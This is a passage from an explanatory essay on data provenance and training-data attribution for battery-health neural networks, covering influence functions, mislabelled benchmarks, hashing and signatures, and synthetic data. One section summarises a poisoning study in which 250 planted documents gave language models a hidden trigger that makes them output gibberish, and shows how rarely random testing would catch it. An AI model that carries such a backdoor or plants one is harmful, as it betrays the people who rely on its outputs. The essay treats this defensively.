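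Neural networks can vary far more between training runs. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trained object detectors with three seeds on each of eight datasets, and the standard deviation of the score across seeds ranged from 12 to 43 per cent of the mean. For a language model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance due to the choice of test questions. An investigator who deletes some suspicious labels, retrains once with a new seed and gets a better network therefore has little evidence that deleting the labels helped.

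### Removing one example at a time

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The most direct method, leave-one-out retraining, is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs.

A straight line fitted to four measurements is a small enough model to work through by hand. Suppose a cell has capacities of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2 ampere-hours at cycles 0, 50, 100 and 150. The line with the smallest squared error is:

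capacity = 2.04 − 0.0052 × cycle

With all four measurements, the predicted capacity reaches the end-of-life value of 1.4 ampere-hours near cycle 123. The first three lie exactly on the line 2.0 − 0.004 × cycle, which reaches 1.4 at cycle 150, so the last measurement shortens the predicted life by about 27 cycles.

With thousands of examples and a large network, retraining once for each example takes too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Instead of removing an example, they calculate how the trained weights would respond if it counted very slightly less in the total loss, then extrapolate to full removal:

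*ŵ*₋z − *ŵ* ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *ŵ*)

- *z* is the example to remove, and *n* is the number of training examples.
- *ŵ* is the set of trained weights, and *ŵ*₋z is what training would give without *z*.
- ℓ(*z*, *ŵ*) is the loss on *z*. Its gradient, ∇ℓ, lists how fast that loss changes as each weight changes.
- *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how firmly the data as a whole holds the weights in place. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

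To estimate the effect on a test example, *z*ₜ, Koh and Liang multiply this by the gradient of the loss on that example:

change in loss on *z*ₜ ≈ (1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*z*ₜ, *ŵ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *ŵ*)

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number. If that number is positive, removing *z* would increase the error on the test example.

In the battery example, the two weights are the line's intercept and slope. At cycle 150 the line gives 1.26 but the measurement is 1.20, so the gradient is (0.12, 18). The Hessian has the rows (2, 150) and (150, 17,500). The formula then changes the intercept by −0.012 and the slope by +0.00036, and the adjusted line reaches 1.4 near cycle 130. Repeating this for each measurement gives:

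| Measurement removed | End of life after refitting | End of life by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cycle 123 | – |
| Cycle 0 | 122 | 123 |
| Cycle 50 | 122 | 122 |
| Cycle 100 | 116 | 118 |
| Cycle 150 | 150 | 130 |

The formula correctly identifies the last measurement as the most influential, but accounts for only 7 of the 27 cycles. The error is large because the last point has a leverage of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it pulls the line strongly towards itself. For a straight line, the formula gives the true change in the weights multiplied by one minus the leverage, which is 0.3 here. In a linear model with thousands of examples, most leverages are tiny and the formula is nearly exact.

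Neither column shows whether the 1.2 is correct. As with the failed runs in NASA's data, the engineer needs the test record to tell a software fault from a cell that had begun to fail.

The effects of several examples do not always add up, either. Suppose the last row appears twice by mistake. The line now reaches 1.4 near cycle 120. Removing one copy moves that point to cycle 123, but removing both moves it to 150. Adding the two separate effects would predict a shift of 7 cycles instead of 30. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also warns that sums of individual scores can discard the joint effects of a group. These joint effects matter for a faulty tester channel, which produces many similar errors.

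### Why the formula is fragile in deep networks

Koh and Liang derived the formula by assuming that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A straight-line fit meets both conditions. A deep network usually meets neither, but Koh and Liang found that the formula could still give useful information about a small one.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the influence-function formula with retraining on a small dataset of iris flowers. It measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 neurons per layer reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. These networks were tiny by modern standards, and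 retraining started from the existing weights, which should have favoured the formula.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, separated the mismatch into five causes:

1. Retraining normally starts from random weights, but the formula looks only at the neighbourhood of the existing ones.
2. To make *H* invertible, analysts often add a damping term, which holds the answer close to the existing weights.
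3. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. Computers can only approximate *H*⁻¹ for a large network.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of how the network would change if an example counted less but the predictions had to stay close to the present ones. These estimates can help an engineer find mislabelled examples, but they do not show what a network trained without those examples would have done on the hill.

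Training without particular examples could produce many different networks, depending on random choices such as the seed and the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) found that the scores from influence functions and two other popular methods changed with the order of the training data. To account for this randomness, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a change in the distribution of networks that training might produce. In one example, removing a training point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A battery developer would want to know about such a point, because removing it would make the network's safety depend more on the random seed.

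### How well recent methods predict the effect of removing data

An investigator, however, must explain one particular network. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) attributes the behaviour of a single network by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. It then works backwards through the training run, from the output to the first update. At each step it calculates how a small change in the weight given to each example would have affected the final output, and it adds up these contributions. This gives the exact influence function without approximating *H*⁻¹.

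Researchers test such methods by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining after each removal, and calculating the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses on a test example. They average the correlation over many test examples. Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, and removed 1 per cent of its training images at a time. MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

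An exact influence function still extrapolates in a straight line. On the four battery measurements it would give cycle 130, as the formula does. This is why MAGIC's score falls as a larger share of the training data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ResNet-9 and found a score of 0.91 with 1 per cent removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent.

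The computing required is another limit. Explaining one prediction takes 3 to 5 times as much computing as training the network, which is practical for one accident but not for a thousand test results. Chen and colleagues reduced the computing by measuring combinations of predictions. They explained 500 predictions with 50 or 100 backward runs instead of 500, but the scores were much lower.

For much larger models, researchers usually work from the final weights alone. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applies such a method to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples. Retraining a model that large is impractical, so Li, Le and colleagues checked the method's predictions directly only on GPT2-small, a much smaller language model. They removed 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024 and averaged the effects over 50 seeds.

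| Study | Model | Method | What the researchers removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 | MAGIC | Random 1% | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 | MAGIC | Random 1%; 5% | 0.91; 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 | Cheaper version, 50; 100 runs | Random 1% | 0.34; 0.45 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million weights | MAGIC | Random 1%; 5% | Above 0.99 for both |
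| Chen and colleagues | Language model, 92 million weights | Cheaper version, 50; 100 runs | Random 1% | 0.39; 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT2-small | LoRIF | Single examples | 0.40 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT2-small | LoGRA, an earlier method | Single examples | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.40 is enough to suggest where to look first, but not to establish what caused an accident. The higher scores may not carry over to an investigation, because they come from random removals, whereas an investigator would want to remove every label from one channel. Those labels share the same error, so their joint effect may be much harder to predict than that of a random 1 per cent.

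In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that repetition in training data can make the source of a behaviour harder to identify. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. They measured what share of the right documents each attribution method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. A plain search for matching words did well throughout, because each fact contained distinctive words.

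Part of the problem was that the usual loss has almost no gradient on words the model already predicts confidently, so the documents from which it learned a fact well can get little credit. Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share by 35 to 72 percentage points. Battery data may have the same problem. Neighbouring discharges are nearly identical, and a network that has memorised a wrong label has almost no error on it, and so almost no gradient.

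These tests used images and text. *GUILD* (2026) brings MAGIC closer to engineering by estimating how each recorded robot movement affects performance in the target setting. A battery network may be small enough that engineers can retrain it without some of the data and measure the effect directly. Suppose training takes two minutes and the labels came from ten tester channels. Twenty runs with all the data and twenty without each channel make 220 runs, or a little over seven hours. This is possible only if somebody recorded which channel produced each label. Removing each of 623 labels in turn, with twenty seeds each, would take 17 days and could still miss a fault shared by a whole channel.

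### What an investigator could establish after a failure

With full records, the investigator first confirms which version of the network was in the bus and runs it on the logged readings. If it gives the same wrong estimate, the fault is reproducible. If it does not, the investigator checks the installed software and the log before turning to the training data. The investigator then rebuilds the network to check the training record, and looks up how many cold, worn cells the record contains. If there are some and their labels came from channel 6, the investigator can correct the labels and retrain with the original seed and with twenty others. If the overestimate disappears in nearly all of these runs, that is good evidence that the labels caused it. The investigator could also try MAGIC, but only if the developers used a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth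 effects. Many standard procedures lack this property, and changing the procedure after the accident would mean studying a different network.

Partial records are probably more common. Suppose the developers kept the weights and the final dataset, but not the seeds or the tester channels. The investigator can still reproduce the wrong estimate and look for gaps in the data. Retraining would show whether this data tends to produce networks with the fault, but not how this particular network would have behaved if it had been trained on other data. The investigator could use attribution scores to list suspicious labels, but would have no calibration record to check them against. A developer who used NASA's original files would be in this position, able to remove the data from one cell at a time but not the data from one instrument.

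If the developers kept no records beyond the network itself, the investigator can still run it on the logged readings and test it on newly measured cells. These tests may show that the network overstates the health of worn cells below freezing, which is enough to withdraw it from winter service. But missing winter data, a faulty ammeter and mislabelled cells could all produce the same error, and the investigator could not tell which to fix before anyone trains the next network.

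## What a sound provenance record does not guarantee

Complete records give an investigator the best chance of tracing a bad estimate to a faulty batch of labels, but they do not ensure that the labels are correct. Errors can also enter the data before anyone starts the record, and two datasets with separate records can share a fault.

### Wrong measurements, faithfully recorded

Gering, Shirk and colleagues (2023), in *Battery data integrity and usability*, describe such an error at Idaho National Laboratory. They aged cells of about 2.9 ampere-hours at up to 29 amperes, so they needed tester channels built for high currents. They also measured capacity at 0.145 amperes, a current so low that a full discharge took about 20 hours.

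The tester's specification allows an error in the current of 0.025 per cent of full scale, whatever the actual reading. On the 50-ampere range the permitted error is therefore:

0.00025 × 50 A = 12.5 mA, and 12.5 ÷ 145 = 8.6 per cent of the test current

On the tester's 0.5-ampere range, the same specification allows an error of only 0.09 per cent.

Gering and colleagues checked the tester against a precision meter. On the 50-ampere range, the tester delivered less current than its target, so the calculated capacity was about 1.5 per cent too high. The current was off by only about 2 milliamperes, well within specification, so the tester could have had a valid calibration certificate. On another channel, with a single 30-ampere range, the slow measurements did not properly capture the cells' small loss of capacity.

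Polarisation is a second source of error, which even a perfect ammeter would not remove. During a fast discharge, lithium ions move through the cell's liquid electrolyte too slowly to keep up with the current, so the voltage reaches its lower limit while usable charge remains. Much of this apparent loss of capacity disappears if the cell rests, but with short rests it builds up from one cycle to the next. A label from a fast discharge may therefore mix permanent wear with a temporary effect. Gering and colleagues suggest resting a cell until its voltage changes by less than one millivolt a minute, and measuring permanent wear with slow discharges. NASA discharged cells 5, 6, 7 and 18 in about an hour, so polarisation may have affected their labels.

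A good record does help with both problems. A reviewer who knows the tester's model and range can calculate the largest error the specification allows, and one who knows the current and the resting times can judge whether polarisation is likely. NASA's description of its original cells does not name the tester, which rules out the first calculation. But the specification gives only a limit on the error. To find the actual error, the Idaho team needed a better instrument and a cell still available to test.

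### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Labels that people assign by judgement can be wrong even when the source of the data is known. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard test of document classification. Its 400,000 scanned pages come from a public archive of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. About 10.5 per cent of the labels were wrong, rising to 31.3 per cent among pages labelled as letters.

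The best reported accuracy on this test is 98.8 per cent, so the model's output differed from the label on 1.2 per cent of pages. If 10.5 per cent of the test labels are wrong, as in the whole collection, the output must have matched a wrong label on at least 9.3 per cent of pages (10.5 − 1.2). The model's true accuracy could then be no higher than 90.7 per cent.

Some of these errors are debatable. The original publishers never defined the 16 categories, so Larson and Leach wrote the definitions, and someone else might distinguish letters from memos differently. The missing definitions are a fault in the data requirements, and no record of the pages' origin would have corrected it.

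Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four sets of photographs, including KITTI, which shows street scenes and is used in self-driving car research. They asked people to mark every visible object and had at least 11 annotators judge each one. KITTI went from 39,597 labelled objects to 63,348, an increase of 60 per cent. But many of the new objects were small, or lay in areas that the original annotators had chosen to ignore. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators strongly agreed, the number missing from the original labels was only 2.4 per cent of the original total.

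Penquitt and colleagues also found that the relabelling changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same. The missing labels matter less to a researcher comparing two detectors than to an engineer whose safety requirement sets a minimum score, because they can move the score across that minimum.

Developers can increase the share of wrong labels in a dataset by collecting difficult cases. A model may "fail" on an example because the label is wrong, so selecting examples that models get wrong favours bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines test sets built this way and cites an estimate that at least 5.8 per cent of the labels in one of them, ImageNet-A, are wrong.

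The same thing could happen with battery data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 health labels are wrong, and the network's predictions differ strongly from 18 of those 20 and from 49 of the 980 correct ones. If a developer collects these 67 cases as a "hard" test set, 27 per cent of its labels will be wrong, compared with 2 per cent in the full set. If the developer then retrains the network until it passes, the network will have learned to repeat the errors.

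To relabel a random sample of batteries, a second laboratory would have to remeasure those cells before they age further. This would expose a faulty ammeter at the first laboratory, but not a mistake that both laboratories make, such as resting every cell too briefly.

### Data that somebody corrupted before the record began

Data poisoning can require very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models, the largest with about twenty times as many weights as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents to the training text. These documents were intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

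The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The attack did not work with 100 documents. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

The figure of 250 does not apply to a battery network, because such a network is far smaller and learns from measurements. But the result is another reason to distrust a provenance requirement stated as a percentage. The largest model's training text would fill about 155 million documents the length of the harmful ones. If the developers had known the origin of 99.99 per cent of them, about 15,500 would still have been untraced, 62 times as many as the attack needed.

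Digital signatures, like hashes, protect data only after someone applies them. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it ties a file's exact contents to a person or organisation. The table compares what hashes and signatures can detect.

| What happens | Hash published with the file | Publisher's signature | What else could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody replaces a file after publication | Detects it | Detects it | An older copy |
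| Somebody replaces both the file and its hash | Misses it | Detects it, unless the attacker has the key | A copy of the hash stored elsewhere |
| An employee alters a log, then hashes and signs it | Misses it | Misses it, but identifies the signer | A log from a second instrument |
| An outsider edits a public web page just before somebody copies it | Misses it | Misses it | A review of recent edits before copying |
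| A program loses rows before it saves the log | Misses it | Misses it | A separate count of the rows on the tester |
| Somebody saves the same readings in another format | Raises a false alarm | Raises a false alarm | A comparison of the readings themselves |

Hashes are most useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, because the content at an address can change after the publisher lists it. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), a hash taken before any attack fully protects against later substitution. Checking hashes also leads users to reject content with harmless changes, so they lose some good data.

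Edits made just before copying are harder to stop. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and agencies in four countries, cites an estimate that attackers could have corrupted up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in this way. It recommends that collectors vary the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits long enough for review. Reviewers may still miss a subtle change.

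Rows can be lost without an attack, and an integrity check can miss the loss. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) describes a test in which a program read only some of the rows in its source and then copied those rows exactly. The integrity check passed because it compared the copy with what the program had read, not with the source. A separate count of the rows at the source revealed the loss.

Laboratories can reduce these risks by starting the record earlier. *snaproot* (2026) presents a system for registering hashes that can register a file as a device captures it. A battery tester could similarly sign each log while writing it, leaving technicians little opportunity to alter the readings before signing. But users would still have to trust the tester and its software. The *snaproot* system also cannot confirm the description attached to a file, such as the cell number.

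### Synthetic data and the program that made it

Synthetic data can have a perfect record of origin, since a developer can store the program, its settings and its random seed, and then regenerate exactly the same values. The record shows only that the program produced the values, not that a real battery would have behaved that way.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Recovering large-scale battery aging dataset with machine learning*, generated capacity labels for batteries that operators rarely discharge fully. Using cells they had aged quickly in a laboratory, they trained a small neural network to estimate capacity from four features of the charging curve. Batteries in ordinary use age differently, so the researchers corrected the network's estimates with three capacity measurements, taken when the battery was new, halfway through its life and at the end.

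The correction is a curve through three points. Let *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ be the network's estimates at the three measurements, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ the measured capacities. For any other estimate *x*, the corrected capacity is:

*L*(*x*) = *p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ + *p*₃*C*₃

where, for example, *p*₁ = (*x* − *b*₂)(*x* − *b*₃) ÷ [(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₃)], and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose the network estimates 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 ampere-hours at the three points, but the measurements are 2.0, 1.84 and 1.6. For a cycle between the second and third measurements, the network estimates 1.7. The three multipliers are then −0.2, 1.0 and 0.2:

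*L*(1.7) = −0.2 × 2.0 + 1.0 × 1.84 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.76 Ah

The dataset would therefore give 1.76 ampere-hours for a cycle in which nobody measured the capacity. A reviewer could trace that number to the charging curve, the network and all three measurements, and still not know whether it was right.

Tang and colleagues checked the accuracy of such numbers by trying the method on laboratory cells whose capacity they had measured throughout. They used three commercial cell types and two patterns of ageing for each. The root-mean-square error was at most 0.86 per cent, and they estimate that the method can save up to 90 per cent of the testing time. They also report that health models trained on the generated labels lost less than 0.5 per cent in accuracy compared with models trained on laboratory labels.

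These are good results for training data, but they have limits. The paper calls the 0.86 per cent a "maximum error", although a root-mean-square error can hide much larger errors in single cycles. The cells were tested only in the laboratory, as stand-ins for batteries in service. The method assumes that charging conditions stay much the same throughout a battery's life, which may not hold for a bus that charges outdoors in both winter and summer. A developer who needs the end-of-life measurement also has to wait until the battery is worn out.

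A simulator built on physical equations can also depend on measured data, because developers usually fit its parameters to real cells. The record should therefore identify those cells and the conditions in which the simulator was compared with measurements. If a developer fits the simulator to cell 5, trains a network on its output and then tests the network on cell 5, the training data will contain information about the test cell.

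Synthetic data is safest in training, because measurements from real cells can later expose its faults. If the test labels also come from the generator, a network can score well by learning the generator's mistakes.

### Pretrained models with undisclosed training data

A battery team may also rely on a model that somebody else trained, such as a large language model that cleans its logs. The team then inherits whatever was in that model's training data, and the developers of such models reveal little about that data.

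*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before, though some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the list of companies. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. IBM scored 95, so commercial developers can disclose much more than most do.

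EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Regulators could not enforce the rule until 2 August, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

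Even a conscientious summary may not show an engineer whether a particular battery archive was in the training data. The law requires broad coverage rather than technical detail, so a developer could comply by naming its largest public datasets without mentioning the archive.

For smaller shared models, Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues, which found that 44.2 per cent of 32,111 models on Hugging Face had a model card, the equivalent of a data card. None of these figures is specific to batteries. A supplier of a small battery health estimator might keep excellent records, so a buyer should ask about them.

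Testing the model on cells measured after the supplier finished it can make up for much of the supplier's secrecy. The NSA recommends that buyers also obtain assurances about the data's sources and a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. These are worth requesting, but a supplier can honestly sign the certificate without having searched very hard for such material.

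Fresh tests are much weaker against a hidden trigger like the one in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Suppose the trigger appears by chance in one use in a million. The probability that 3,000 random tests include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent

An attacker can supply the trigger on purpose, so the team cannot judge the risk by how often the trigger appears in ordinary use. The team could perhaps accept the risk if the trigger appeared only by chance. A team that cannot examine the training data can limit what the model can do, for instance by having an engineer approve each proposed row deletion.

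### Datasets that share a source

Engineers naturally trust a result more if it holds on several datasets. That is reasonable only if the datasets could have gone wrong independently.

Larson and Leach found that research on document classification had largely lost this protection. They examined 34 papers that report results on the tobacco documents. Twenty-nine tested document classification only on data from that archive, including six that added a second dataset drawn from it. Twenty-two of the 34 also used the archive, or data derived from it, for the first stage of training. The second dataset provided little independent evidence about a method's performance, because both datasets contained the same kinds of documents from one industry.

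Larson and Leach also found that 35.2 per cent of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The rate was nearly the same for the validation pages, so they concluded that the duplicates entered when the publishers assembled the collection, not when they split it. Lawyers had also put identification codes on 92 per cent of the pages, and a program that used only these codes classified 69 per cent of the pages correctly. The accuracy of models that worked from images alone fell by up to 28 percentage points on documents from other sources.

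Battery datasets can share a source in similar ways. The renamed copies of NASA's files are the simplest case, but two datasets with different cells can also share an instrument. Suppose both laboratories' capacities contain the same error *s*, because they used the same rig, and each also has a small error of its own, *e*₁ or *e*₂. If two identical cells have a true capacity *C*, the difference between the measurements is:

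(*C* + *s* + *e*₁) − (*C* + *s* + *e*₂) = *e*₁ − *e*₂

The shared error cancels out. The two datasets could agree to within 0.1 per cent while both were 2 per cent too high.

Partial sharing also reduces the value of extra datasets. If *n* datasets have equally large errors, with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent datasets:

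*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With four datasets and a correlation of 0.6, the result is about 1.4. Nobody is likely to know the correlation exactly, but the formula shows how quickly the benefit shrinks.

Engineers can detect copied files without provenance records, even when the hashes differ, because two separate discharges would not produce the same random noise. A shared ammeter is much harder to detect, since it leaves no duplicate readings. To rule it out, an engineer has to compare the two laboratories' instrument records or measure similar cells on equipment that neither laboratory used.

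### Whether paperwork displaces testing

A team with a fixed budget could fairly object that describing old data takes time away from measuring new cells, which can expose faults that nobody thought to describe. Forms can also create false confidence. Blankvoort and colleagues designed their assessment partly for "bad faith" summaries, in which a provider leaves fields empty or fills them with unclear or unhelpful information. A manager who sees a completed form may cancel a test that would have found a fault.

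How long provenance work takes depends greatly on when people do it. If a technician took five minutes per label to write down the channel, current range, last calibration and resting time, the 623 usable discharges from NASA's four cells would take about 52 hours, and the tester's software could record most of this automatically. Replacing labels that lacked these records would mean ageing new cells, which Tang and colleagues say generally takes months or years. Late repairs to document datasets are slow too. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages, which would take about 1,100 hours even at ten seconds a page. The original publishers could have avoided some of the errors by writing down what each category meant.

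The objection is stronger when investigating the data's history would not change any decision. For example, a long investigation of an old training set would be a waste if the team already plans to replace it. But the investigation is part of the testing when its findings could lead the team to discard a test result or forbid winter use.

The usual approach is to match the effort to the possible harm. The NSA does this for some security measures, advising organisations to choose the level of protection for stored data based on their needs and a risk assessment. For the battery network, a team might divide the work as follows.

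| Use of the health estimate | Records | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a date for maintenance | Source, version and reference capacity of each dataset | A modest number of new cells |
| Sets the charge gauge on a bus | Also the cell, channel, current range and calibration behind every test label | At least 59 new cells, complete packs and a trial in service |
| Helps to set the energy reserve of an electric aircraft | Also logs signed by the tester, checks with a second instrument, and the history of every reused model | All of these, plus flight trials and tests by an independent team |

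The requirements in both columns increase together, so a team can never use more paperwork to justify less testing. If time runs short, the team should first cut the history of training data it can replace, and keep the records that make its test results believable.

The weakness of scaling the effort this way is that people often collect data before anyone knows how dangerous its eventual use will be. The group at NASA Ames, for example, had little reason to keep records fit for certifying an aircraft. Laboratories can allow for this by always recording facts that are quick to note and easy to lose, and leaving expensive audits until somebody proposes a dangerous use. A technician can write down the tester's current range in a few seconds on the day of the test, but ten years later there may be nobody left who knows it.
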